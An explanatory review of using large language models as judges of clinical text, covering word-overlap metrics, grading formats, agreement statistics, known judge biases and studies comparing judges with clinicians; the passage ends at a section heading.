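# Language models as judges of clinical text: the medical knowledge they need and the difficulty of writing their instructions

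## How a language model grades clinical text

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another system's text by following a person's written instructions. In medicine, the text is usually something a clinician would otherwise have to write or check. It may be a visit note that software drafts from a recording of the consultation, or a discharge summary, which describes a hospital stay for whoever treats the patient next. Other examples are summaries of long patient records and answers to medical questions.

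Clinicians can grade all of these, and their review remains the standard against which every other method is judged, but it is slow and expensive. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, point out the irony that software meant to save clinicians' time uses up that time when it has to be evaluated. Interest in automated judges has grown for this reason. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 7 studies from 2024 that used an LLM judge on a healthcare task, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of these 134 studies, 54 concern decision support, such as diagnosis, triage and counselling. Another 28 concern clinical NLP, the computer processing of medical text, and most of those deal with notes and summaries. The rest mainly cover medical question answering and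 communication with patients.

### Why counting shared words does not work

Before LLM judges, developers mostly scored a generated text by how closely it matched a reference text from a human expert. The best-known score of this kind is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is the share of words in the reference that also appear in the generated text. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

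Suppose the reference note has "heartburn" and the generated note has "burning chest sensation", an example from *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from the clinical documentation company Augnito. A clinician can read the two phrases as the same complaint, but their ROUGE-1 score is zero because they share no words.

The opposite mistake, a high score for wrong text, is more worrying. Suppose the reference is "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) and the generated text is "evidence of pulmonary embolism". Four of the five reference words recur, so ROUGE-1 is 0.8, a very high score for a sentence that reverses the finding. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) describes the same weakness in whole documents, where a summary with a high ROUGE score may still leave out critical negative findings.

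Later scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, which helps with the heartburn example but less with the embolism one. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that such scores can remain insensitive to negations, numbers and names, and a clinical note consists largely of those.

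Clinical notes can score higher on word overlap and still be rated worse by physicians. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to write the note that accompanies a patient from the emergency department to a ward. On ROUGE-2, which measures word overlap with reference notes, the model's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' own notes 0.088. Three emergency physicians then read both notes for 50 patients and preferred the physicians' notes, rating them 4.90 out of 5 for correctness against 4.52 for the model's, and 4.50 for safety against 4.06. The model's higher ROUGE-2 score is probably due partly to style. The reference notes came from a set that the research team had edited by hand, and the model was trained on 1,500 notes from the same set, so it would tend to phrase things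 the way the references did.

ROUGE-L also correlated weakly with physicians' scores in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*. The correlation was 0.325, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering. Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) found low correlations with experts too, in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*. They explain that the score measures similarity to one reference summary, although many different summaries would have been acceptable.

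*Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* defends ROUGE, arguing that notes usually give medications, findings and diagnoses in exact terms, so counting recovered words is a practical stand-in for counting recovered content, especially in long notes. This is partly right, since ROUGE will drop a little if "metformin" is missing from the generated note. But it will drop by the same amount for any other missing word, and the score doesn't show which word is missing.

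### One grading, step by step

Vachhani and colleagues describe a patient who has burning pain in the upper abdomen after meals, is woken by it at night, and has taken ibuprofen daily without food for six months. The transcript of the patient's conversation with the physician is the *source record*. A language model uses it to write a SOAP note, which is the *candidate text*. SOAP is the standard layout for a visit note, with sections for what the patient reports (Subjective), what the examination shows (Objective), the clinician's Assessment, and the Plan. The note lists peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis under Assessment, although the physician never said those words.

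Suppose the judge must check the note for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source neither makes nor reasonably supports. This is the *criterion*, the one quality being judged. The judge's *instructions* give a procedure for applying it. Croxford and colleagues divide a prompt containing such instructions into a description of the task, the material the judge needs, and the rules for the evaluation, including the form of the answer.

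In the procedure of Vachhani and colleagues, the judge starts with a list of facts from the transcript and a list of claims from the note, then compares each claim with the facts. The claim "post-prandial pain" is medical language for the fact "pain after every meal", so the *verdict* is "supported". If the note also contains a family history of diabetes but the patient said there was none, the verdict on that claim is "hallucinated", and the judge adds a one-sentence *explanation* that the transcript contradicts the claim.

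The ulcer is harder to judge, and the verdict depends on the instructions. Vachhani and colleagues wrote two versions, which lead to opposite verdicts on the same transcript and note. Under the first, the judge must mark as hallucinated any information that "was not directly stated in the conversation", so the diagnosis fails. The second also allows a "medically reasonable inference" of the kind a trained clinician would draw, so the diagnosis passes.

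The explanation is useful because a clinician can check it against the record, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its verdict. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments in which the final answer often stayed the same after researchers cut short a model's written reasoning or put errors into it.

A judge's grades also depend on which texts it is given. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the judge received the original instruction, a clinician's reference summary and the candidate. For one task, it split the candidate into as many as 60 claims and labelled each as supported by the reference, contradicted by it, or not addressed. The "not addressed" label is ambiguous because the model that wrote the candidate may have invented the detail, or the detail may be in the patient's record and the clinician may have left it out. A judge that has only the reference cannot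 tell which. The judges in *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) had both the reference note and the dialogue it was based on.

Checking claims also misses omissions, because it starts from what the candidate contains. If a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no claim about the allergy for the judge to check. To find an omission, the judge has to start from the source and identify what a clinician would have wanted in the note. A list of facts doesn't show which ones are relevant enough to include.

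### Scores, preferences and alarms

In the ulcer example, the judge has to label each claim. Most judges instead give a verdict on a whole text or a section of it, in one of three formats. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the three formats and their risks.

In pointwise grading, the judge reads one text and places it on a scale. A typical task is to rate how succinct a radiology summary is from 1 to 5. *When Reasoning Hurts* used this format to compare models that write visit notes, scoring the notes for faithfulness, clinical coverage, hallucination, safety and organisation. If the scores are wrong, a hospital may adopt a model whose notes are worse than its staff believe, or reject a good one.

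In pairwise grading, the judge compares two texts and chooses the better one, or in some setups can call a tie. In *MedSynth* (2025), each judge received a reference note, two candidate notes and a rubric, which is a written set of criteria with rules for scoring them. Three judges from different model families voted and the majority decided, an arrangement known as a jury. When pairwise grading fails, the weaker model wins and is then used to write the notes. Even when the judge chooses correctly, the better note may still be unsafe.

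Pass-or-fail grading asks whether a text contains a defined fault. Pakull and colleagues used it to check for errors in sections of letters that explain a specialist panel's recommendations to cancer patients. This format is the closest to a safety check, and its failures affect patients most directly, because patients read the errors that the judge misses. False alarms also do harm, because clinicians who keep being warned about letters with no errors stop trusting the warnings. Pakull and colleagues consider missed errors worse, so they counted a section as faulty if either of two oncologists had found a major or critical error in it, and they mainly measured how many of those sections the judge caught.

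### How to read an agreement figure

Researchers test a judge by comparing its grades with those clinicians give the same texts. The clinicians' grades serve as the reference standard. Several statistics can summarize the comparison, and they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

A clinician and a language model judge can each accept 90 of the same 100 notes and reject 10, yet disagree about which ones to reject.

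| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Clinician rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of notes on which the two give the same verdict, here 82 plus 2, or 84%. Two raters who each accepted nine notes in ten at random would agree almost as often. They would both accept 81% of the notes (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 82%.

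*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so this judge is barely better than flagging the same number of notes at random. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the faulty notes that the judge catches, here 2 out of 10. A program that accepted every note without reading it would have higher raw agreement than the judge (90% versus 84%), but its kappa and recall would both be 0.

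Kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree, if nearly all the texts fall into one category. Pakull and colleagues therefore prefer Gwet's coefficient, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the 100 notes above, it puts chance agreement at 18% instead of 82%, giving a result of about 0.80 instead of 0.11. On a widely used verbal scale, 0.11 counts as "slight" agreement and 0.80 as "substantial". Both calculations are correct, but the judge still missed eight of the ten bad notes, so recall is the number to check when safety is the concern.

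Scores on a scale need other measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance, in points, between the judge's score and the clinician's. *Rank correlation* (usually Spearman's) measures how closely the two agree on the order of the texts. If a judge gives every note exactly one point more than the clinician does, the rank correlation is 1 and the mean absolute error is one point, but the two never give the same score. That judge can still be used to choose the better of two models, but it is unsuitable for a rule such as "release every note that scores 4 or more", because it would release every note the clinician scored 3. Li and colleagues therefore advise reading correlation and agreement separately.

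The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences between the texts rather than from the raters. Values near 1 mean that it hardly matters who did the rating. If one judge always scores a point too high, the version for absolute agreement falls, but the version for consistency, which Hartman and colleagues used to compare their three physicians, stays the same.

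Finally, some judges give each note a score for how likely it is to be faulty, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a note is flagged. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty note scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good AUC does not guarantee good recall in practice, because recall depends on the cut-off the hospital picks.

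### What depends on the verdict

The harm a wrong verdict does depends on how the verdict is used. It is probably smallest when developers use verdicts to compare models during development. Pakull and colleagues think that a judge with a known bias in one direction may still rank successive versions of a model consistently, provided that whoever reports the scores also reports the bias.

A judge's errors matter more when it is used for screening. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Abridge, a company whose software writes visit notes, to turn users' feedback into a checklist for grading the notes. In offline research, the checklist can help identify notes that are likely to fall below a quality threshold. In a live clinic, this kind of screening saves time only if clinicians look less closely at the notes that pass. With the judge from the worked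 example, eight bad notes in every hundred would then go into the record without a second look.

Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London has used both its clinical staff and an LLM judge to assess AI summaries for cancer care. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which describes that work, warns that an error or omission in a summary can spread into a clinician's understanding of the case, later documentation and what the patient hears.

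Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards to train the model that writes the text. A mistaken verdict can then affect the notes the model writes afterwards. Vachhani and colleagues worry in particular about the strict reading of hallucination. If the judge penalises the model each time it infers an ulcer from burning pain and six months of ibuprofen, the model may learn to leave such diagnoses out. Its notes would then match the transcript more closely but omit what the next doctor most needs to know.

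## Why most evidence on LLM judges comes from outside medicine

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that made LLM judges a standard method, was about chatbots. It examined which chatbots people preferred and whether a language model could predict those preferences well enough to replace most human judgments. Clinical studies such as *Beyond Literal Summarization* still cite it as the source of the method.

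### What the 2023 study measured

The researchers wrote 80 questions, called MT-Bench, in eight categories such as writing, role play, mathematics and coding. Each question had a follow-up. For example, one question asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and its follow-up asked for the same post with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six chatbots answered all 80, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs and voted for the better one or a tie. The researchers call these raters experts, but most were graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than average crowd workers. The raters earned $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour.

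More votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone could ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose one. Users didn't register and received no pay. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the study used 3,000 of them.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same pairs. On MT-Bench it agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result made the method popular, but it excludes all ties. The researchers also counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4's verdict flipped when the two answers swapped places. For the opening questions, excluding ties removed 484 of 1,343 votes. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 66% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 63% of the time.

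Two people voting at random would agree on half the pairs if ties are excluded and on a third if they are included. Correcting for this chance agreement, as kappa does, turns 85% agreement without ties into 0.70 and 66% agreement with ties into about 0.49. GPT-4 matched the human raters with or without ties, but the raters agreed only moderately with each other, as expected when much of the question is a matter of taste.

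Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots being compared, from about 70% when the two were similarly good to close to 100% when one was far better.

### The biases it found

To test for *position bias*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer each question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. When a verdict changed with the order, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. The bias was weaker for questions with a right answer. Verdicts stayed the same in 86% of cases for mathematics and coding, but in only 36% for the humanities.

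*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers that are no better. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so that every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. A judge with this bias could prefer a clinical note that lists every medication twice, which would not help a clinician.

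The study's evidence on *self-preference*, where a judge favours its own answers, was inconclusive. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often with GPT-4 as judge than with human raters, and Claude-v1's won 25% more often with Claude-v1 as judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. A later result suggests a broader preference for machine-written text. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes a GPT-4 judge called G-EVAL that scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even where human raters preferred the human-written ones.

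GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers as correct, a weakness that may matter more for medicine than the others. The researchers gave it ten mathematics questions with answers from two weaker chatbots, showing the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but as a judge it copied mistakes from the answers it was shown. Asking it to solve the problem itself first reduced the failures to 6 in 20, and showing it a reference answer reduced them to 3.

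General research on LLM judges has continued. *JudgeBench* (2024) found that a judge built on GPT-4o chose correctly in about 57% of its comparisons, not far above guessing, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models trained specifically to judge. The models in the early experiments are long out of date, and so are their exact percentages, but the tests, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them, can be used on any judge.

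### Why medicine came later

A study like this needs raters, texts and a model to act as judge, all of which are easy to get for general text. Most people can tell whether a blog post about Hawaii is good, so students and anonymous website visitors can serve as raters. The researchers invented the MT-Bench questions, and Arena users agreed to the release of their conversations, so other groups could download the texts and the votes. Anyone was free to send this material to a commercial model.

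Clinical raters cost far more. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. To test it, three clinicians each labelled the same 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about seven minutes per statement for the three combined. The MT-Bench raters' pay implies that they spent less than two minutes on a question. At the students' rate of $35 an hour, the VeriFact labels would have cost about $57,000, and clinicians are paid more.

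The published studies reflect the shortage of raters. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges in health care. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the other 36 was three.

Patient records are also hard to obtain. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, with or without LLM judges. Only 5% of the evaluations used data from real patient care. Researchers who have records often can't send them to a commercial model. Li and colleagues point out in their review of 134 studies that this restriction can rule out outside services for "protected health information", the term in US privacy law for health records that identify a patient.

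The alternative is to run an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on the hospital's own computers. In 2023 this was barely an option. When Zheng and colleagues tried the open model Vicuna-13B as a judge, it gave the same verdict after the order of the answers was swapped in at most 16% of cases, and between 22% and 79% of its replies, depending on the prompt, were not in a usable format. Training it on 20,000 human votes raised its consistency to GPT-4's 65%, but a hospital would have needed a similar number of votes from clinicians. Open models have since improved much, and half of the healthcare studies that Li and colleagues found from the first two months of 2026 used at least one.

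### What does not carry over to clinical text

The general studies rest on the assumption that an educated reader is a good enough rater. A student reading a discharge summary will notice bad grammar but will probably miss that the patient went home on two drugs that should not be taken together. Experiments can test whether a general-purpose model does any better, and the next section describes one in dietetics and mental health.

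One study that Genovese and colleagues summarise suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on the criterion. Five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions, which three experts had also labelled. The judges' average accuracy was 99% for grammar and 98% for agreement with scientific consensus, but 70% for the extent of possible harm, 68% for missing content and 49% for empathy. The consensus figure overstates the judges' ability, because few answers went against the consensus and a judge that approved everything would also have scored well. Still, the judges caught nearly all of the 35 plausible but wrong answers that the researchers had added to test them.

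Another assumption is that the raters' preference is the right answer. When MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Changing a vote does no harm when the subject is a travel blog, but whether a patient has a penicillin allergy is a matter of fact. If a clinician drops a correct objection after reading a fluent explanation, the reference standard gets worse while the agreement figure rises.

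The 2023 study also combined several qualities into one verdict. Its standard prompt asked the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and then pick a winner. Creativity is undesirable in a medication list. More seriously, strengths can make up for faults in a single verdict, so a clear and thorough note with one wrong dose may beat a plainer note whose doses are all correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study "largely neglects safety" and that a fuller evaluation would separate the qualities it combined.

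MT-Bench questions are also self-contained, whereas a clinical text refers to a patient whom the judge knows only through the documents it receives. VeriFact often labelled clinicians' sentences as unsupported because they mentioned things missing from the record. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found no study among their 49 that assessed whether judges take the patient's context into account. Even a judge with the full record can go wrong if it treats anything the record doesn't state as invented, as in the ulcer example. *Beyond Literal Summarization* attributes this error to methods borrowed from ordinary summarisation.

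Finally, some of the 2023 comparisons were easy, such as those between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. A hospital choosing between two note-writing products is more likely to be comparing two good ones that occasionally make small but important errors. That choice resembles the evenly matched pairs, where agreement was about 70% and position bias was strongest.

### How far clinical research has caught up

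Clinical studies involving LLM judges are no longer few. Li and colleagues found 134, nearly all from 2025 or later. Part of this growth is probably wider use of the name, since their search looked for phrases such as "LLM as a judge" in titles and abstracts. Li, Akhtar and colleagues searched more broadly and included far fewer studies overall, but they found 12 from 2024, compared with 7 in the larger review. By either count, judges are a small part of the field. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 21 of the 134 judge studies use a judge on clinical documentation.

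Most of the judges are general-purpose models given medical instructions. OpenAI's models appear in 90 of the 134 studies, Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27; some studies use several. The most common judge is GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is now well behind the best. Nearly all the studies (132) rely on prompt engineering, usually by writing a rubric into the instructions. Only 18 combine several judges' verdicts, 10 train the judge further, and 6 let it look up reference material while judging.

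The review also collected figures on how well judges agree with human experts:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These figures look encouraging, but they come from fewer than 36 of the 134 studies, and the tasks are very different. The highest agreement rate is for scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, the highest kappa is for rating the quality of medical images, and the highest correlation is for one part of a rubric on psychosocial safety. None of these is much like checking a discharge summary. The closest match is VeriFact, which agreed with clinicians on 89% of the short factual claims it checked. The lowest kappa, 0.59, comes from a study of discharge summaries and conversations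 that explain them to patients, where raw agreement was 80%.

A judge's agreement with human raters can also fall sharply when the texts change. In one study in the review, a judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human raters when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. A judge meant to catch errors should therefore be tested on texts that contain them.

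Clinical researchers have seldom checked for the biases known since 2023. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues examined, 36 tested for no bias. Three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for length bias. Position bias mainly affects pairwise grading, which only 7 of the studies used, so the lack of tests for it is partly excusable. Failing to test for self-preference is harder to defend, because 27 of the studies used only GPT models as judges. If a GPT model also wrote the text, the two models may lack the same medical knowledge, in which case the judge will miss the errors that the writer was most likely to make.

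Newer work is starting to fill these gaps. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, published in September 2026, compared a judge with physicians on patients' questions about surgery and found that the judge's overall performance estimates were close to the physicians'. Pakull and colleagues tested judges on clinical text in all three grading formats, and the later section on testing covers their results.

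Li and colleagues know of no large controlled study that keeps the clinical task fixed while changing the judge's design, for example by replacing a single judge with a jury or letting the judge look things up. They therefore decline to recommend a design for any particular task. Advice from the general literature may not transfer to clinical tasks. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a jury of three smaller models agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did on a set of trivia questions (kappa 0.91 against 0.84). They also describe a smaller comparison on summaries of patient records, where a single judge that reasoned step by step or had extra training was more reliable than a jury. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which had made GPT-4 more consistent on MT-Bench, made GPT-4o a worse judge of those summaries.

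## What an evaluator of clinical text has to know

A clinician who checks a note uses several kinds of knowledge at once, mostly without noticing. A language model can have some of them and lack others.

### The kinds of knowledge

At the most basic level, an evaluator has to know when different words mean the same thing. Lasix is a brand name for furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid. If the transcript uses one name and the note uses the other, a judge without this knowledge will wrongly report one drug as invented and another as missing. Near-equivalents are harder to judge. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes an LLM judge of diagnoses that agreed with a physician in 96.5% of 200 cases. The disagreements were mostly about how specific a diagnosis has to be, such as whether "pneumonia" matches "possible lung infection or tumor progression". The two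 may be close enough for an emergency doctor deciding whether to admit the patient, but probably not for the patient's oncologist.

An evaluator needs more than a list of official names and synonyms to settle such questions. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, researchers added false diagnoses to patients' notes. They first searched each chart for the condition's official title and its listed synonyms to make sure the patient didn't have it. Clinicians reviewed 24 of the additions and decided that 10 were not false. The researchers suspect the search missed conditions recorded under another name or an abbreviation.

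A judge also has to know which conclusions the findings support. The judge in the ulcer example allowed too little clinical inference, but judges can also allow too much. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge checked whether each of 300 generated texts gave the patient a particular sensitive diagnosis. It marked 51 texts as doing so, and a human annotator rejected 19 of those verdicts. In 15 of the 19, the judge's only evidence was symptoms. Low mood and poor sleep, for instance, are consistent with depression, but many people who have both are not depressed.

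An evaluator has to know which facts matter in order to judge omissions. If a summary after a hip replacement leaves out the blood thinner, the patient may get a clot, whereas leaving out a childhood tonsillectomy would probably do no harm.

The harm from an error depends on the drug or disease as well as on the mistake. Writing "daily" instead of "weekly" hardly matters for a skin moisturiser, but the same mistake can kill with methotrexate, which many arthritis patients take once a week. Judges seem fairly good at assessing how serious an error is when they are shown it. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), a judge rated whether speech-recognition errors had no, minimal or significant impact on the clinical meaning of a conversation. Its kappa with the reference labels was 0.82. It did worst on the errors with minimal impact, as did both clinicians who rated the same errors.

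An evaluator also has to know the conventions of clinical notes. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Taiwanese discharge summary that lists past illnesses as "DM (diabetes mellitus): denied" and "Hypertension: +". The plus sign means the patient has high blood pressure, and "denied" means only that the patient reported no diabetes. Some conventions are local. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* tested a model that read hospital notes to find patients who lived in long-term care. It missed only two, one because the note used an acronym and the other because it used an informal name for a particular facility. Its 21 false alarms included three patients whose notes only recommended a future placement. The model was a classifier, but a judge checking the same notes would need to know the same things.

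Finally, the right answer can depend on the date and the hospital. Dai and colleagues point out that how hospitals assign diagnosis codes changes with clinical guidelines, institutional policy, staff training and billing. A model's training data stop at a fixed date. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about eye disease around the start of 2026. The models' developers gave cut-off dates between June 2024 and August 2025. A model has no information about a guideline change made after its cut-off unless someone supplies it.

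### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested whether a general-purpose judge would choose the same answers as experts. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, who averaged about 10 and 15 years of experience respectively. For each field they wrote 25 instructions of the kind a client might give a chatbot, on topics such as food allergies or anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer them. The experts saw both answers in random order, chose the better one overall and explained why. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer. GPT-4, the judge, did the same task once with an ordinary prompt and once with an *expert persona*, an instruction to act as a dietitian or psychologist.

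With the ordinary prompt, the judge agreed with the dietitians on 64% of overall preferences and with the psychologists on 60%. The persona raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so disagreement among experts explains part of the judge's disagreement with them. After correction for chance, however, the judge's agreement with the experts under the ordinary prompt was only 0.28 for dietetics and 0.20 for mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts.

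Agreement on the narrower questions varied widely:

| Question | Dietitians, ordinary prompt | Dietitians, persona | Psychologists, ordinary prompt | Psychologists, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
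| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

These differences are weak evidence that telling a model to be an expert makes it judge like one, because they rest on very few instructions. With 25 instructions and two narrower questions for each, a category covers only about ten instructions per field, so the fall in clarity from 70% to 40% would amount to about three instructions. The overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25. If so, the persona improved the result on only one instruction in each field.

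Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten lay raters per field through an online platform and asked them which answer was better overall. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, close to GPT-4's result without ties in the 2023 chatbot study. With the persona, agreement fell to 76%. So the judge predicted ordinary readers' preferences on medical subjects fairly well, but was much worse at predicting experts' preferences. The researchers suspect that this gap comes from training, since developers tune models mostly on feedback from lay people, but they did not test this explanation.

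The written reasons suggest that the judge, GPT-4, lacked knowledge that the experts used. The experts brought in facts from outside the two answers, while GPT-4 mostly repeated details from the question or the answer. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader which condition they probably had, based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes should have explained the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4 often raised no such objection. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the psychologists often wanted less detail. One explained that a long list of symptoms might needlessly worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. To see that problem, the judge would have to know something about the likely reader as well as the disorder.

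### Finding what an answer leaves out

Omissions should be the hardest test of this knowledge, because nothing in the text points to them. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions in chatbots' answers to patients, and counted an answer as incomplete if it left out information whose absence could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care.

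The study used two datasets. MedExpert has 108 questions written by clinicians in prenatal care and young adult mental health, each with answers from five models. Clinicians listed the omissions in all 540 answers and rated each omission as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. An answer counted as complete if it had no omissions or only mild ones, and 34% were incomplete. The second dataset was 1,281 conversations selected from HealthBench, a large benchmark with criteria that clinicians wrote for each conversation. An answer there counted as complete if it met at least three quarters of its criteria. This cut-off is strict, since 77% of the answers were incomplete even though HealthBench supplies them as ideal answers.

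The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, a general open model; OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model with extra biomedical training; and GPT-5 Mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI. Each used three rubrics. The coarsest was a three-point scale for whether the answer omitted anything it shouldn't. Another was a five-point scale, from a critical omission with high potential for harm to an answer that anticipated the patient's needs. The most detailed was a checklist specific to the question, and the judge marked each item as met or not met. For MedExpert, the judge had to write this checklist itself after seeing two similar HealthBench questions with their criteria.

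The table gives each judge's AUC for detecting incomplete answers. Where a judge has two figures, the second is for a few-shot prompt with examples graded by clinicians.

| Dataset and rubric | Llama 3.3 | OpenBioLLM | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, three points | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.58 |
| HealthBench, five points | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| MedExpert, three points | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
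| MedExpert, five points | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.55 |
| MedExpert, checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The scores range from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The biomedical model did no better than the general ones. On MedExpert, where clinicians identified the omissions themselves, no judge scored above 0.56.

DeLucia and colleagues tested whether such a judge could still reduce the number of answers that a hospital's clinicians have to read. With the cut-off set low enough to catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers. A random 90% of the answers would also contain about 90% of the incomplete ones, so using the judge was no better than choosing answers at random.

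#### Why examples raised one score and not the other

The few-shot prompts looked like a great success on another measure, F1. This combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are incomplete:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On HealthBench with the three-point scale and no examples, Llama flagged almost nothing. Its precision was 0.95, but its recall was only 0.04, for an F1 of 0.07. With examples, precision fell to 0.85, while recall rose to 0.47 and F1 to 0.61.

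Most of that gain came from Llama flagging more answers. Since 77% of the HealthBench answers were incomplete, a judge's extra flags will usually be correct even if it can't tell complete answers from incomplete ones. A program that flagged every answer without reading it would have a precision of 0.77, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.87. That F1 is higher than the best in these tests, 0.83, but the program's AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

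Becoming stricter doesn't in itself raise a judge's AUC. If a judge lowers all its scores by a point, it flags more answers but leaves them in the same order, and AUC depends only on the order. DeLucia and colleagues describe AUC as flat, which is fair on average. The mean gain across the twelve comparisons in the table was under 0.02, although Llama gained 0.10 in one and GPT-5 Mini lost 0.06 in another. Besides adding examples, the few-shot prompts instructed the judge to search actively for missing information and to work through four steps before scoring, which would make almost any judge stricter.

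#### The circular condition

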